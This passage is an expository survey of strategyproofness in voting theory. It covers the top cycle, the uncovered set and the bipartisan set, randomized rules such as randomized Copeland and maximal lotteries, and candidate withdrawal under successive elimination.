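A pessimist, who judges a set by its worst member, would tell voter 1's lie in the three-cycle because it replaces a possible win for c with a certain win for b. An optimist, who judges a set by its best member, would not tell it. *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs* (Duggan and Schwartz, 2000) extended the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to set-valued rules, assuming almost nothing about how voters expect ties to be broken.

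In one common form, their theorem covers rules for three or more alternatives that treat all voters equally and let each alternative win alone in some profile. Under such a rule, an optimist or a pessimist can sometimes gain by lying unless the winning set always includes every voter's favourite. In the example with five alternatives, the top cycle left out voter 3's favourite, d, so an optimist or a pessimist can sometimes manipulate it.

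The table shows how a voter who ranks a over b over c compares some pairs of sets.

| Does she prefer... | Kelly's extension | Fishburn's extension | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} to {a, b}? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {a, b} to {a, b, c}? | No | Yes | Yes |
| {a, b} to {a, c}? | No | No | Yes |
| {b} to {a, c}? | No | No | Yes |
| {b} to {a, b, c}? | No | No | Yes |

Brandt and Lederer object that the Duggan–Schwartz theorem and similar results need a voter who would lie to change the outcome from {a, c} to {b}, and that perhaps no voter has such preferences. Some voters might, though. A voter who values b almost as much as a, and thinks each member of {a, b, c} is equally likely to be chosen, gains from voter 1's lie. Fishburn-strategyproofness rules out only lies that would help every voter with a given ranking, whatever her utilities and whatever the tie-break.

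### The characterization of the top cycle

Brandt and Lederer consider set-valued rules that work for every finite number of voters, who submit rankings without ties. Their first theorem uses four conditions:

- A rule is pairwise if its result depends only on the majority margins.
- It is non-imposing if each alternative is the sole winner in some profile.
- It is homogeneous if replacing every voter with the same number of copies never changes the result.
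- It is neutral if renaming the alternatives on the ballots renames the winners in the same way.

A dominant set rule always returns a dominant set, though not necessarily the smallest. Such a rule is robust if, whenever the set it returns for one profile is also dominant in a second profile, it returns that set or a subset of it for the second profile.

Three robust rules give different results in the example with five alternatives. The top cycle returns {a, b, c}. The Condorcet non-loser rule, which excludes only an alternative that loses to all the others, returns {a, b, c, d}. The Condorcet rule, which returns the Condorcet winner if there is one and every alternative otherwise, returns all five.

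The first theorem is that a pairwise, non-imposing, homogeneous and neutral rule is Fishburn-strategyproof if and only if it is a robust dominant set rule.

The second theorem drops neutrality and replaces non-imposition with set non-imposition, which requires every non-empty set of alternatives to be the outcome of some profile. The top cycle is the only pairwise and homogeneous rule that is Fishburn-strategyproof and set non-imposing. For example, it returns {a, b} if a and b tie and both beat every other alternative.

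To see why set non-imposition singles out the top cycle, suppose that a robust dominant set rule returns more than the smallest dominant set, D, in some profile. Then it cannot return D in any profile. If it did, robustness would require it to return nothing outside D in the original profile, because D is dominant there.

None of the conditions in the second theorem is redundant. Borda's rule fails only strategyproofness, and the Condorcet rule fails only set non-imposition. The omninomination rule, which returns every alternative that some voter ranks first, fails only pairwiseness. A variant of the top cycle that treats one-vote defeats as ties is not homogeneous, because doubling the electorate turns a one-vote defeat into a two-vote defeat.

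The theorems also require the number of voters to vary. If it is fixed, the Pareto rule meets all the conditions of both theorems but is not a dominant set rule. The Pareto rule excludes an alternative only if all voters prefer the same other alternative to it. When the number of voters is known, the margins show which preferences are unanimous. Brandt and Lederer avoid this problem by considering only majoritarian rules, which use the majority relation but not the size of the margins. For m alternatives, m² + 2 voters are then enough.

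### Why robust dominant set rules are strategyproof

This half of the first theorem has a short proof. Suppose honest ballots produce the set Y, one voter's lie produces a different set X, and she prefers X to Y under Fishburn's extension.

If the lie only removes winners, X is part of Y, and she prefers everything in X to everything the lie removed. Her honest ballot already favors X over the removed alternatives, so the lie cannot have helped X beat them. X beats them after the lie because it is dominant then, so it also beats them when she is honest. X also beats everything outside Y under honest ballots, because Y is dominant. X is therefore dominant under honest ballots, and by robustness the honest result contains nothing outside X. This contradicts the fact that the honest result is Y, which is larger than X.

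Suppose the lie adds winners. She then prefers each of them to everything in Y. Y beats them under honest ballots, and her honest ballot already counts against Y in those contests, so Y still beats them after the lie. X is dominant after the lie, so nothing outside X can beat a member of X, and all of Y must therefore belong to X. Y then beats the added winners and everything outside X, which makes Y dominant after the lie. By robustness, the new result contains nothing outside Y, which contradicts the assumption that the lie added winners.

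The converse is much harder to prove. Brandt and Lederer use the fact that adding two voters with opposite rankings never changes the result of a pairwise rule. This lets them work out how the winners respond to changes in single contests without tracking whole ballots. They show that reordering losing alternatives has no effect and that an alternative wins alone exactly when it is the Condorcet winner. They then show that the result always contains the whole top cycle.

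A rule that meets the conditions of the first theorem must therefore ignore the size of the margins, even though the conditions do not explicitly require this. Robust dominant set rules also prevent any coalition of voters from obtaining, by lying, a set that all its members prefer under Fishburn's extension.

### Dominated alternatives and the uncovered set

The main disadvantage of the top cycle is that it can return Pareto-dominated alternatives. For example, inserting d just below c on every ballot in the original three-cycle gives the rankings abcd, bcda and cdab. Then a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. A chain of victories leads from each alternative to every other, so the top cycle returns all four, including d, although every voter prefers c to d.

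The uncovered set, another set-valued rule, avoids this. One alternative covers another if it beats the other and everything the other beats. The uncovered set contains every alternative that no other alternative covers. In the example, c covers d because it beats d and also beats a, the only alternative that d beats. The uncovered set is {a, b, c}.

An alternative covers every alternative it Pareto-dominates. If everyone prefers c to d, each voter who prefers d to some third alternative also prefers c to that alternative, so c beats whatever d beats. The uncovered set is therefore Pareto-optimal, meaning it never includes a Pareto-dominated alternative.

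With at most four alternatives and no majority ties, the uncovered set is also Fishburn-strategyproof. From five alternatives on it is not, as a profile from Brandt and Brill shows:

- Voter 1 ranks d, e, a, b, c.
- Voter 2 ranks c, b, a, e, d.
- Voter 3 ranks b, c, e, a, d.
- Voter 4 ranks e, a, b, d, c.
- Voter 5 ranks d, c, a, b, e.

Every contest ends three votes to two. Alternative d beats only c, and b beats both of them, so b covers d. The uncovered set is {a, b, c, e}. If voter 1 swaps her last two alternatives, b and c, then c beats b. Then b no longer covers d, and nothing else does, so the uncovered set contains all five alternatives. The lie adds d, voter 1's favourite, and removes nothing, so she prefers the new set under Fishburn's extension.

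Brandt and Brill use this profile against the bipartisan set, which comes from a game between two players. Each player names an alternative, and a player whose alternative beats the other's wins a point from the opponent. The bipartisan set contains the alternatives that a player names with positive probability in some equilibrium. In a three-cycle, the game is rock-paper-scissors, so all three belong to the set.

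In the profile above, the equilibrium strategy is to name a, b and c with equal probability, so the bipartisan set is {a, b, c}. Voter 1's lie enlarges it to all five alternatives, adding her two favourites, d and e. The top cycle contains all five before and after the lie, so she gains nothing under that rule.

The lie does not count as a gain under Kelly's extension, because the final choice might be a if she is honest and c if she lies. Brandt (2010) proved in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* that the bipartisan set and the uncovered set are Kelly-strategyproof.

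The proof for the bipartisan set uses set-monotonicity, which means that moving a losing alternative down a ballot never changes the winners. Suppose a voter's lie changes the winning set from Y to X, and she prefers X under Kelly's extension. Let m be the member of X that she likes least. She then likes nothing in Y more than m. A third ballot ranks m and everything she honestly prefers to m at the top, in the order of the false ballot, and everything else below, in her honest order. Changing the honest ballot into this one moves no member of Y below anything it was above, so the result is still Y. By the same reasoning, changing the false ballot into it leaves the result at X, which is a contradiction because the third ballot cannot produce both X and Y.

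The uncovered set is Kelly-strategyproof even though it is not set-monotonic. It always contains the minimal covering set, which is set-monotonic, and the two are equal whenever the minimal covering set has a single member. Brandt shows that these conditions are enough for Kelly-strategyproofness.

### An impossibility found by computer

In *Finding Strategyproof Social Choice Functions via SAT Solving*, Brandt and Geist (2014) asked whether any neutral majoritarian rule could be both Fishburn-strategyproof and Pareto-optimal. They first proved that a neutral majoritarian rule is Pareto-optimal exactly when it never returns a covered alternative. If one alternative covers another, there is a profile with the same majority relation in which every voter prefers the covering alternative. A majoritarian rule returns the same winners for both profiles, so to be Pareto-optimal it must exclude the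 covered alternative from both.

With five alternatives there are about 10¹⁸ neutral majoritarian rules, too many to check one by one, so Brandt and Geist wrote the conditions as a logical formula. For each tournament and each set of alternatives, the formula has a variable that is true if the rule returns that set for that tournament. Neutrality greatly reduces the work, because the 1,024 tournaments on five alternatives fall into only 12 types when the names of the alternatives are ignored.

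They then ran a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy such a formula. Within seconds it showed that none exist, so no neutral majoritarian rule for five alternatives has both properties. The result extends to larger numbers by induction. If there were a suitable rule for six alternatives, one could build a suitable rule for five by adding an alternative that loses to all the others and applying the larger rule. Since no suitable rule for five exists, none exists for six, and the same argument applies to each larger number in turn.

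In the journal version of the paper, Brandt and Geist (2016) explain how to turn such a computer search into a proof that people can read. They isolate a minimal part of the formula that is contradictory on its own.

Results from the same program suggested that no Fishburn-strategyproof majoritarian rule returns smaller sets than the top cycle, and confirmed this for five, six and seven alternatives. Brandt and Lederer later proved it for all larger numbers of alternatives, for rules that meet the conditions of their first theorem.

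### How serious the objection is

Brandt and Lederer think the risk that the top cycle includes Pareto-dominated alternatives is tolerable. In a large electorate, voters are unlikely to be unanimous about any pair of alternatives. Most real elections also seem to have a Condorcet winner. The top cycle then contains only that alternative, which is never Pareto-dominated.

This reply is weaker for small committees, whose members may easily agree that one option is worse than another. It also doesn't help much when there is no Condorcet winner. The top cycle may then contain most or all of the alternatives, which leaves the choice among them to the chairperson or the lottery. Lederer acknowledges that the second theorem can be read as an impossibility result, because it implies that no Pareto-optimal rule meets all its conditions.

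Giving up the pairwise condition solves the problem of dominated alternatives. A rule that first removes all Pareto-dominated alternatives and then takes the top cycle of the rest is Fishburn-strategyproof and Pareto-optimal. Reversing these two steps gives a rule that voters can manipulate. The original rule is not pairwise, because adding two voters with opposite rankings leaves every margin unchanged but can end a unanimous preference.

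Allowing ties in ballots creates a more serious limit. Brandt proves that if voters may be indifferent between alternatives, no Condorcet-consistent set-valued rule for three or more alternatives is even Kelly-strategyproof. The proof uses a symmetrical profile in which some alternative x must be among the winners, and two voters rank x last and are indifferent between all the others. If both of them move the same other alternative, y, to the top of their ballots, y becomes the Condorcet winner and wins alone. If they make this change one after the other, one of the two changes must remove x from the winning set. The voter who makes that change benefits from misreporting her preferences, because x is the only alternative she dislikes.

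*On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* (2021) extends the negative result to all non-imposing majoritarian rules when there are at least three alternatives and three voters. The positive results for the top cycle, the uncovered set and the bipartisan set therefore apply only when voters have strict preferences.

### What voters know

Strategyproofness in these theorems protects against a voter who knows every other ballot, but Fishburn's extension assumes that she knows nothing about how ties will be broken. Brandt and Lederer point out that some American states settle tied elections by lottery and that the Vice President breaks ties in the Senate. Voters may know that a lottery gives every tied candidate an equal chance, and a senator can often guess how the Vice President will vote. With that knowledge, they may be able to gain from lies that Fishburn's extension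 does not count as beneficial.

Voters may also know less about the ballots than the theorems assume. In *Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information*, Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori (2025) study voters who know only which set would win if they voted honestly. In their model, which uses Kelly's extension, a voter lies only if, given what she knows, the lie could help her and could not hurt her.

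The plurality example shows how little information a voter may need to manipulate the result. The fifth voter ranks b over c over a. If she knows only that {a, c} will win, she knows that a and c are tied and that b is behind, so switching her vote from b to c is certain to make c the sole winner.

Berzi and colleagues analyse plurality voting, Borda's rule and negative plurality, which elects the alternatives with the fewest last places. They find that the three rules differ considerably and that the scope for manipulation depends strongly on the numbers of voters and alternatives. They do not study the top cycle, but its Kelly-strategyproofness carries over to their setting when preferences are strict. A lie can help a voter with limited information only if it succeeds against at least one possible set of ballots, and under the top cycle no lie succeeds, even for a voter who knows all the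 ballots.

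## The randomized Copeland rule: a winner drawn by lottery

The top cycle leaves the final choice open, so whether a voter gains by lying depends on how they expect that choice to be made. A randomized rule settles this by specifying each alternative's probability of winning.

The randomized Copeland rule draws two alternatives at random and elects the one that beats the other. If they tie, a fair coin decides. With m alternatives there are m(m−1)/2 pairs, so each pair comes up with probability 2/(m(m−1)). An alternative that beats k others wins in k of these pairs, which makes its chance of election proportional to its Copeland points. A Condorcet winner beats all m−1 others, so its chance is

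(m−1) × 2/(m(m−1)) = 2/m.

This is two thirds with three alternatives but only one fifth with ten. An alternative that loses every contest is never elected.

The rule is strategyproof. Suppose the draw picks x and y, and a voter prefers x. Only her ranking of x against y can now affect the result, and ranking y higher could only change the winner from x to y. The same holds for every pair, so a false ballot cannot raise her expected utility, whatever her utilities are.

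In the three-cycle, each alternative wins with probability 1/3. If voter 1, who ranks a over b over c, swaps a and b on her ballot, b wins with probability 2/3, c wins with probability 1/3, and a never wins. This misreport moves a probability of 1/3 from her first choice to her second and leaves her last choice as likely as before.

### Gibbard's theorem on lotteries

Gibbard's 1977 theorem shows that every strategyproof randomized voting rule is a mixture of unilateral rules, which depend on only one ballot, and duple rules, which choose between two fixed alternatives. The randomized Copeland rule is a mixture of duple rules, one for each pair of alternatives.

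The proof uses two conditions on what happens when a voter swaps two neighbouring alternatives on her ballot. A rule is nonperverse if the alternative that moves up never becomes less likely to win. It is localized if the swap does not change the chances of any alternative outside the swapped pair. A randomized rule is strategyproof exactly when it is both nonperverse and localized.

The two conditions are sufficient because a voter can turn her honest ballot into any false one by swapping neighbouring alternatives, each time raising an alternative above one she honestly prefers. Each swap either leaves the probabilities unchanged or moves probability from the better alternative to the worse one, so her expected utility never rises.

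The conditions are also necessary. If a rule is perverse, a voter can gain by a single swap on her ballot. If it is not localized, some voter can reorder her ballot to raise the chance that one of her top few alternatives wins. She gains if she values all of those alternatives at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0.

Gibbard derives the mixture by first separating out the influence each voter has regardless of how the others vote, which gives the unilateral rules. The remainder consists of a fixed lottery that ignores the ballots and a part that splits into duple rules, because its response to a swap of x and y depends only on how voters compare those two.

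Random dictatorship, which draws a voter and elects her favourite, is a mixture of unilateral rules. The randomized Borda rule gives each alternative a chance proportional to its Borda score, where a first place is worth m−1 points, a second place m−2, and so on down to 0. It belongs to both families because it is equivalent to drawing one voter and two alternatives at random and electing the alternative she prefers.

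Suppose three voters rank a over b over c, a fourth ranks b over a over c, and a fifth ranks c over a over b. The three rules give these chances:

| Rule | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Randomized Borda | 8/15 | 1/3 | 2/15 |
| Randomized Copeland | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A majority ranks a first, yet under each rule it loses at least a third of the time.

Gibbard presented random dictatorship and the random-pair rule as unattractive examples, and judged all mixtures of this kind "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". He also proved that, with at least three alternatives, a strategyproof rule that never elects a Pareto-dominated alternative must be a random dictatorship, though voters may have unequal chances of being the dictator.

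Even random dictatorship can produce a lottery when every voter would prefer a different one. Suppose one voter ranks a over b over c, another ranks c over b over a, and both value b at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Electing the favorite of a randomly drawn voter gives each an expected utility of 0.5, while electing b would give each 0.9. Gibbard showed that only an ordinary dictatorship is strategyproof and always avoids such outcomes.

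### Why no strategyproof lottery can guarantee more than 2/m

*Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) shows that, with at least three voters and three alternatives, the highest chance of winning that a strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner is 2/m, where m is the number of alternatives. The randomized Copeland rule is the only strategyproof rule that reaches this bound and treats all voters and all alternatives equally.

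The proof first makes an arbitrary strategyproof rule symmetrical by renaming the voters and alternatives at random before applying it. This keeps the rule strategyproof and does not lower its guarantee. The proof then uses a theorem that Barberà published in 1979 to split the symmetrical rule into two parts. In the first part, an alternative's chance of winning depends only on its positions on the ballots, and in the second, only on how many voters prefer it to each rival.

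In the second part, each pair of alternatives effectively has the same total probability to divide between its two members. An alternative belongs to m−1 pairs, so even if it receives the full probability from every one, its total is only 2/m.

The part based on positions cannot guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability above 2/m either. In some profiles, at least half the alternatives are potential Condorcet winners, meaning that each could become one if voters reordered the other alternatives and left it where it was. This reordering would not change the alternative's positions, so its probability would stay the same and must already be at least the guaranteed one. Since the probabilities of these m/2 or more alternatives sum to at most 1, the guarantee is at most 2/m. A closer analysis shows that it is strictly lower, so a rule that attains the bound must use only the part based on pairs.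 Such a rule must also always choose the majority's preferred alternative from the pair, because a Condorcet winner may win each contest by the smallest possible majority.

The uniqueness result requires equal treatment of alternatives. Another rule places the alternatives in a circle, draws two neighbours at random and elects the majority winner. It also elects a Condorcet winner with probability 2/m, since that alternative is in two of the m neighbouring pairs, but the other alternatives' chances depend on their positions in the circle. The bound also requires at least three voters. With two, a Condorcet winner is the favourite of both, so random dictatorship always elects it.

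### The trade-off with efficiency

A randomized rule is ex post efficient if it never elects a Pareto-dominated alternative. The randomized Copeland rule is not ex post efficient. If all voters rank a first and b second, b still beats the other m−2 alternatives and wins whenever the draw pairs it with one of them.

Let α be the smallest chance a rule ever gives a Condorcet winner, and β the largest chance it ever gives a Pareto-dominated alternative. Brandt and colleagues prove that every strategyproof rule for at least four alternatives and five voters satisfies

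β ≥ α(m−2)/(m−1).

Among rules that treat all voters alike and all alternatives alike, only mixtures of the randomized Copeland rule and random dictatorship with equal chances for all voters reach equality. The table gives both values for ten alternatives and 101 voters.

| Rule | Condorcet winner: at least | Pareto-dominated alternative: at most |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0% | 0% |
| Equal chance for every alternative | 10% | 10% |
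| Randomized Borda | 10.1% | 17.8% |
| Randomized Copeland | 20% | 17.8% |
| Coin toss between random dictatorship and randomized Copeland | 10% | 8.9% |

Under random dictatorship, a Condorcet winner may have no chance of election, because a good compromise may be nobody's favourite. For example, if three voters have different favourites but all rank x second, x beats every other alternative by at least two votes to one but can never be elected.

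The coin toss in the last row is another of Gibbard's examples of an unattractive rule. It lies exactly on the best possible trade-off, but by these two measures it is barely better than ignoring the ballots.

Allowing dominated alternatives a small chance of winning does not add many strategyproof rules either. If a strategyproof rule for m ≥ 3 alternatives never gives a dominated alternative a probability above (1−ε)/m, it is a mixture in which random dictatorship has a weight of at least ε. With ten alternatives, a limit of 1% means the rule uses random dictatorship at least 90% of the time.

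### Approximating Copeland and maximin scores

A rule that often misses the Condorcet winner might still tend to elect alternatives that do nearly as well. In *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, Procaccia (2010) divided the expected score of a randomized rule's winner by the highest score in the profile. The rule's approximation ratio is the smallest value of this fraction across all profiles.

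He calculates that, for Copeland scores and at least four alternatives, the randomized Copeland rule has a ratio of at least m/(2(m−1)), which is 5/9 with ten alternatives. The worst case has a Condorcet winner with nine points and nine other alternatives with four points each. The rule elects the Condorcet winner with probability 1/5, so the expected score is 9/5 + 16/5 = 5, against a maximum of 9. Picking an alternative uniformly at random would give an expected score of 4.5, and hence a ratio of 1/2.

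The best ratio that any strategyproof rule can achieve also approaches 1/2 as the number of alternatives grows. Procaccia's proof starts with one voter for every possible ranking, which ties every pairwise contest. It then adds m−1 voters who rank some alternative x first and rotate the order of the others, which makes x the Condorcet winner and gives the others equal scores. For any strategyproof rule, one can choose x and the added voters so that the unilateral rules in the mixture seldom use those voters' ballots and the duple rules seldom include x. The chance that x wins is then at most 4/m.

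Maximin scores are harder to approximate. An alternative's maximin score is the number of voters who support it in its worst contest, and no strategyproof rule has an approximation ratio better than the order of 1/m. In the profiles that prove this, one alternative has the support of more than half the voters in every contest, while each of the others has a rival that all voters but one prefer to it. A randomly drawn pair will probably not include the majority-supported alternative, and no single ballot distinguishes it from the others in the ballot's upper half.

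Procaccia concludes that it is hard to argue that approximation gets around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. He still prefers the random-pair rule to a blind draw, because it gives voters some influence over the result and never elects an alternative that loses to all the others.

### The cost of electing every Condorcet winner

A rule could instead elect the Condorcet winner with certainty whenever there is one, and use chance only when there is none. To see the drawback in the three-cycle, suppose each voter values her first choice at 1, her second at v and her last at 0, and the rule elects a, b and c with probabilities p, q and r.

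Voter 1 ranks a over b over c, so her expected utility is p + vq. If she swaps her top two alternatives, b becomes the Condorcet winner and she gets v. Voters 2 and 3 can make their second choices win in the same way. Their gains are:

- Voter 1 gains v − p − vq.
- Voter 2 gains v − q − vr.
- Voter 3 gains v − r − vp.

Since p + q + r = 1, the gains add up to 3v − (1 + v) = 2v − 1. The average gain is therefore (2v − 1)/3 for every lottery the rule might use. If v is greater than 1/2, at least one voter gains by lying, and who gains depends on the lottery.

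If v is less than 1/2, voters can gain by creating the cycle. Suppose voter 3's true ranking is c over b over a, so that b is the Condorcet winner and she gets v. Reporting c over a over b creates the cycle and gives her r + vq. Voters 1 and 2 can each create it in the same way in the profile where only their own true ranking differs from the cycle, with its last two alternatives swapped. By the same addition, the average gain over the three cases is (1 − 2v)/3.

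As v approaches 1, the average gain in the first calculation approaches 1/3. Therefore, with an odd number of at least three voters, no Condorcet-consistent randomized rule is ε-strategyproof for any ε below 1/3. For single-winner rules, the threshold was 1, so randomization reduces the possible gain from manipulation but does not eliminate it. Rules that add noise to the votes avoid this bound only because the noise can make a Condorcet winner lose.

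The Condorcet rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives every alternative an equal chance. With three alternatives, this rule attains the limit. When there are no majority ties, a voter who lies under it never gains more than |2v − 1|/3. She gains nothing if v = 1/2, because the equal lottery is then worth as much to each voter as her second choice. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, proves that when v = 1/2, every Condorcet-consistent rule that voters cannot manipulate agrees with the Condorcet rule wherever there are no majority ties.

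Lederer proves that even this gap disappears with at least four alternatives and at least five voters, except when there are exactly six or eight voters. If all voters assign the same utilities to first place, second place and so on, then whatever those utilities are, some voter can gain by lying under every Condorcet-consistent randomized rule.

The proof uses the same two kinds of lie. On a scale from 0 to 1, if second place is worth more than 1/2, some voter gains by turning a cycle into a certain win for her second choice. If next-to-last place is worth less than 1/2, some voter whose next-to-last choice is the Condorcet winner gains by creating a cycle. With three alternatives, second place and next-to-last place are the same, so neither case applies when that place is worth exactly 1/2. With four or more, second place is worth strictly more than next-to-last, so at least one case always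 applies. The second case needs five voters, and the proof duplicates each voter to cover even electorates, so the even case starts at ten.

The conflict is less severe for rules that elect an alternative with certainty only when many voters rank it first. Lederer considers a rule that does so when all but at most k voters rank the alternative first, where k is less than half the electorate, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. A voter cannot gain by misreporting her preferences if the difference in value between her first and second choices is at least k times the difference between her second and last. On the scale above, this means v ≤ 1/(k+1). Even with k = 1, the guarantee therefore covers only voters who value their second choice at most half as much as their first.

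One can also restrict the ballots instead of the utilities. Campbell and Kelly showed that majority rule is strategyproof on the set of profiles that have a Condorcet winner. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023) show in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* that essentially no extension of this set allows attractive strategyproof lotteries.

### Maximal lotteries

When there is no Condorcet winner, the Condorcet rule gives every alternative the same chance, even one that loses to all the others. Maximal lotteries instead base the chances on the majority margins. A lottery is maximal if, against any other lottery, a randomly drawn voter is at least as likely to prefer its result as to prefer the other's. Such a lottery always exists, and with an odd number of voters there is only one. If there is a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery always elects it.

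A maximal lottery can also be defined using the game behind the bipartisan set, in which two players each name an alternative and the player whose alternative is preferred by a majority scores one point. If the winner instead scores the majority margin, a maximal lottery is an optimal way to randomize.

*Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) gives an example with five voters. Voters 1 and 2 rank *a* over *b* over *c*, voters 3 and 4 rank *b* over *c* over *a*, and voter 5 ranks *c* over *a* over *b*. So *a* beats *b* by one vote, *b* beats *c* by three, and *c* beats *a* by one. The maximal lottery selects *a* with probability 3/5 and *b* and *c* with probability 1/5 each. Each alternative has an average margin of zero against this lottery, so no other lottery beats it.

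Voter 4 can gain by submitting voter 5's ranking. This swaps the margins of a over b and of b over c, and the new lottery gives c a probability of 3/5 and the others 1/5 each. Her favourite, b, is as likely to win as before, but a probability of 2/5 has moved from her last choice, a, to her second choice, c, so she gains whatever her utilities are.

Maximal lotteries resist manipulation better if voters compare lotteries by the pairwise comparison extension. Under this extension, a voter imagines one draw from each lottery and prefers the lottery that is more likely to give her the better result, regardless of how much better it is. In the three-cycle, voter 1 is then indifferent between the equal lottery and a certain win for b, because the lottery is as likely to give her a as c. She therefore gains nothing by lying, even if she values b almost as much as a.

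According to Brandt and colleagues, maximal lotteries have three properties for such voters. Nobody can gain by abstaining instead of voting honestly. No other lottery is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Under a mild condition on ties, no lie is profitable if either the honest or the false ballot leads to a certain winner. Voter 4's lie is still profitable because neither of her ballots leads to a certain winner. The new result is better for her with probability 13/25 and worse with probability 5/25.

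No Condorcet-consistent rule can prevent all such lies when there are at least four alternatives and an odd number of voters, five or more. With three alternatives, the Condorcet rule, adjusted for majority ties, prevents them all. It gives the alternatives equal chances before and after voter 4's lie, so she has no reason to lie.

The pairwise comparison extension is also debatable as a description of what people want. Suppose a voter ranks a over b over c over d. Under the extension, she is indifferent between b for certain and an even chance of a or d, and between that lottery and an even chance of b or c. Yet she prefers b for certain to an even chance of b or c, so her comparisons are not transitive. A voter who cares how much she stands to win or lose will not compare lotteries this way.

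### Lies that pay for every utility function

Gibbard's definition counts a lie as successful if it benefits the voter under at least one set of utilities that fits their ranking. Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, count it only if it benefits the voter under all of them. This resembles the cautious approach behind Fishburn's extension for sets. The Condorcet rule is strategyproof in this weaker sense for any number of alternatives, but maximal lotteries are not, as voter 4's lie shows.

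Many rules based on scores also pass the weaker test. For example, a rule can make each alternative's chance of winning proportional to its Copeland score raised to a fixed power. In the profile where a Condorcet winner has nine points and nine others have four each, the Condorcet winner's chance is 20% with the first power and about 86% with the fifth. Higher powers bring the rule arbitrarily close to Copeland's own rule, which is impossible for rules that meet Gibbard's definition.

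Brandt and Lederer prove that a rule that uses only majority margins and treats all alternatives equally cannot be both weakly strategyproof and ex post efficient. It is an open question whether a rule that uses other information from the ballots could be weakly strategyproof, ex post efficient and Condorcet-consistent. However, for any positive ε, there is a weakly strategyproof and Condorcet-consistent rule that gives each dominated alternative a probability of at most ε.

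The weaker test can miss lies that benefit a voter who knows her own utilities. Under the Condorcet rule, voter 1 in the three-cycle gives up a chance of a when she lies to make b win, so the lie helps her under some utilities but not others. If she values a at 1, b at 0.99 and c at 0, the lie raises her expected utility from about 0.66 to 0.99.

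## Voting by successive elimination: candidates who withdraw

A candidate who expects to lose can still influence an election by withdrawing. In France's 2017 presidential election, the centrist François Bayrou stood aside to help Emmanuel Macron reach the second round. *Strategic Candidacy Equilibria for Common Voting Rules* (Lang, Maudet and colleagues, 2025) mentions this case and the French legislative elections of 2024, when strategic withdrawals kept more than 100 far-right candidates from winning.

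In French elections, a candidate's withdrawal can help a similar candidate because the two would otherwise split the vote. Withdrawals can also change the winner under rules based on pairwise contests, even though a third candidate cannot split the vote in a contest between two others.

### The procedure

Voting by successive elimination, which committees often use, takes the candidates in a fixed order. The first two face each other in a majority vote, and the loser is eliminated. The winner then faces the third candidate, and so on until one is left. If voters are honest, the rule is Condorcet-consistent, because a Condorcet winner wins every contest she enters.

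Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and the order is a, b, c. Then a beats b in the first round and loses to c in the second, so c wins. If a withdraws, the only contest is between b and c, and b wins it. Candidate a loses either way, so she withdraws if she prefers b to c.

Changing the order doesn't solve the problem. In a three-cycle the last candidate in the order always wins, and the rival she beats can make the other rival win by withdrawing. Any single-winner rule that decides two-candidate elections by majority has the same problem, because whichever candidate it picks from the cycle beats one rival and loses to the other.

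A candidate can still gain by withdrawing when voters look ahead. In a draft of *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (1998) consider the same order with sophisticated voters, who work out what will happen in later rounds. Voter 1, who ranks a over b over c, sees that a would lose to c, so she votes for b in the first round. Voter 2 also votes for b, who wins the round and then beats c. If c prefers a to b, she can gain by withdrawing, because a beats b when nobody else stands.

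### Candidate stability

A rule is candidate stable if no potential candidate can get a result she prefers by withdrawing when all the others stand. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001) proved in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* that essentially only dictatorships have this property.

Their theorem assumes at least three potential candidates, none of whom votes. Voters may rank the candidates in any order. Each candidate may also rank the others in any order but ranks herself first, so a winner never wants to withdraw. The rule must choose a winner from any set of entrants, using only the voters' rankings of those entrants. It must also satisfy unanimity, which means that an entrant wins if every voter ranks her above all the other entrants.

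If such a rule is candidate stable, the same voter's favourite entrant wins whenever all or all but one of the potential candidates stand. The theorem does not restrict who wins when two or more candidates withdraw, because candidate stability concerns only the first withdrawal.

### How the proof works

The first step is to show that a loser's withdrawal never changes the winner. Suppose x wins when everyone stands, but y wins if a loser, z, withdraws. The candidates' own preferences do not affect the result, so z may prefer y to x. In that case z would gain by withdrawing, which contradicts candidate stability.

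*Candidate Stability and Nonbinary Social Choice* (Ehlers and Weymark, 2001) uses this to show that a Pareto-dominated candidate cannot win. Suppose every voter prefers x to y, but y wins when all candidates stand. Then y also wins if a third candidate, z, withdraws. If every voter now moves z to the bottom of the ranking, the election without z is unchanged, so y still wins it. When z returns, the winner must be y or z, because any other winner would also win without z. Repeating this for the remaining candidates moves all of them below x and y, and the winner is still someone other than x. But every voter now ranks x first, which contradicts unanimity. A similar argument covers elections with one candidate missing.

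The last step uses a version of Arrow's theorem. One form of the theorem concerns rules that choose a winner from every set of alternatives, where the winner from a set also wins in any subset that contains it. If such a rule also ignores preferences about unavailable alternatives and never picks a Pareto-dominated alternative, it is a dictatorship.

Candidate stability gives this consistency only between the full field and fields with one candidate missing, so Arrow's original theorem does not apply directly. Grether and Plott had proved a version that needs only large sets. Dutta and colleagues set it aside because it assumes Pareto-dominated alternatives never win, which is stronger than unanimity. Ehlers and Weymark's argument closes that gap and gives a much shorter proof.

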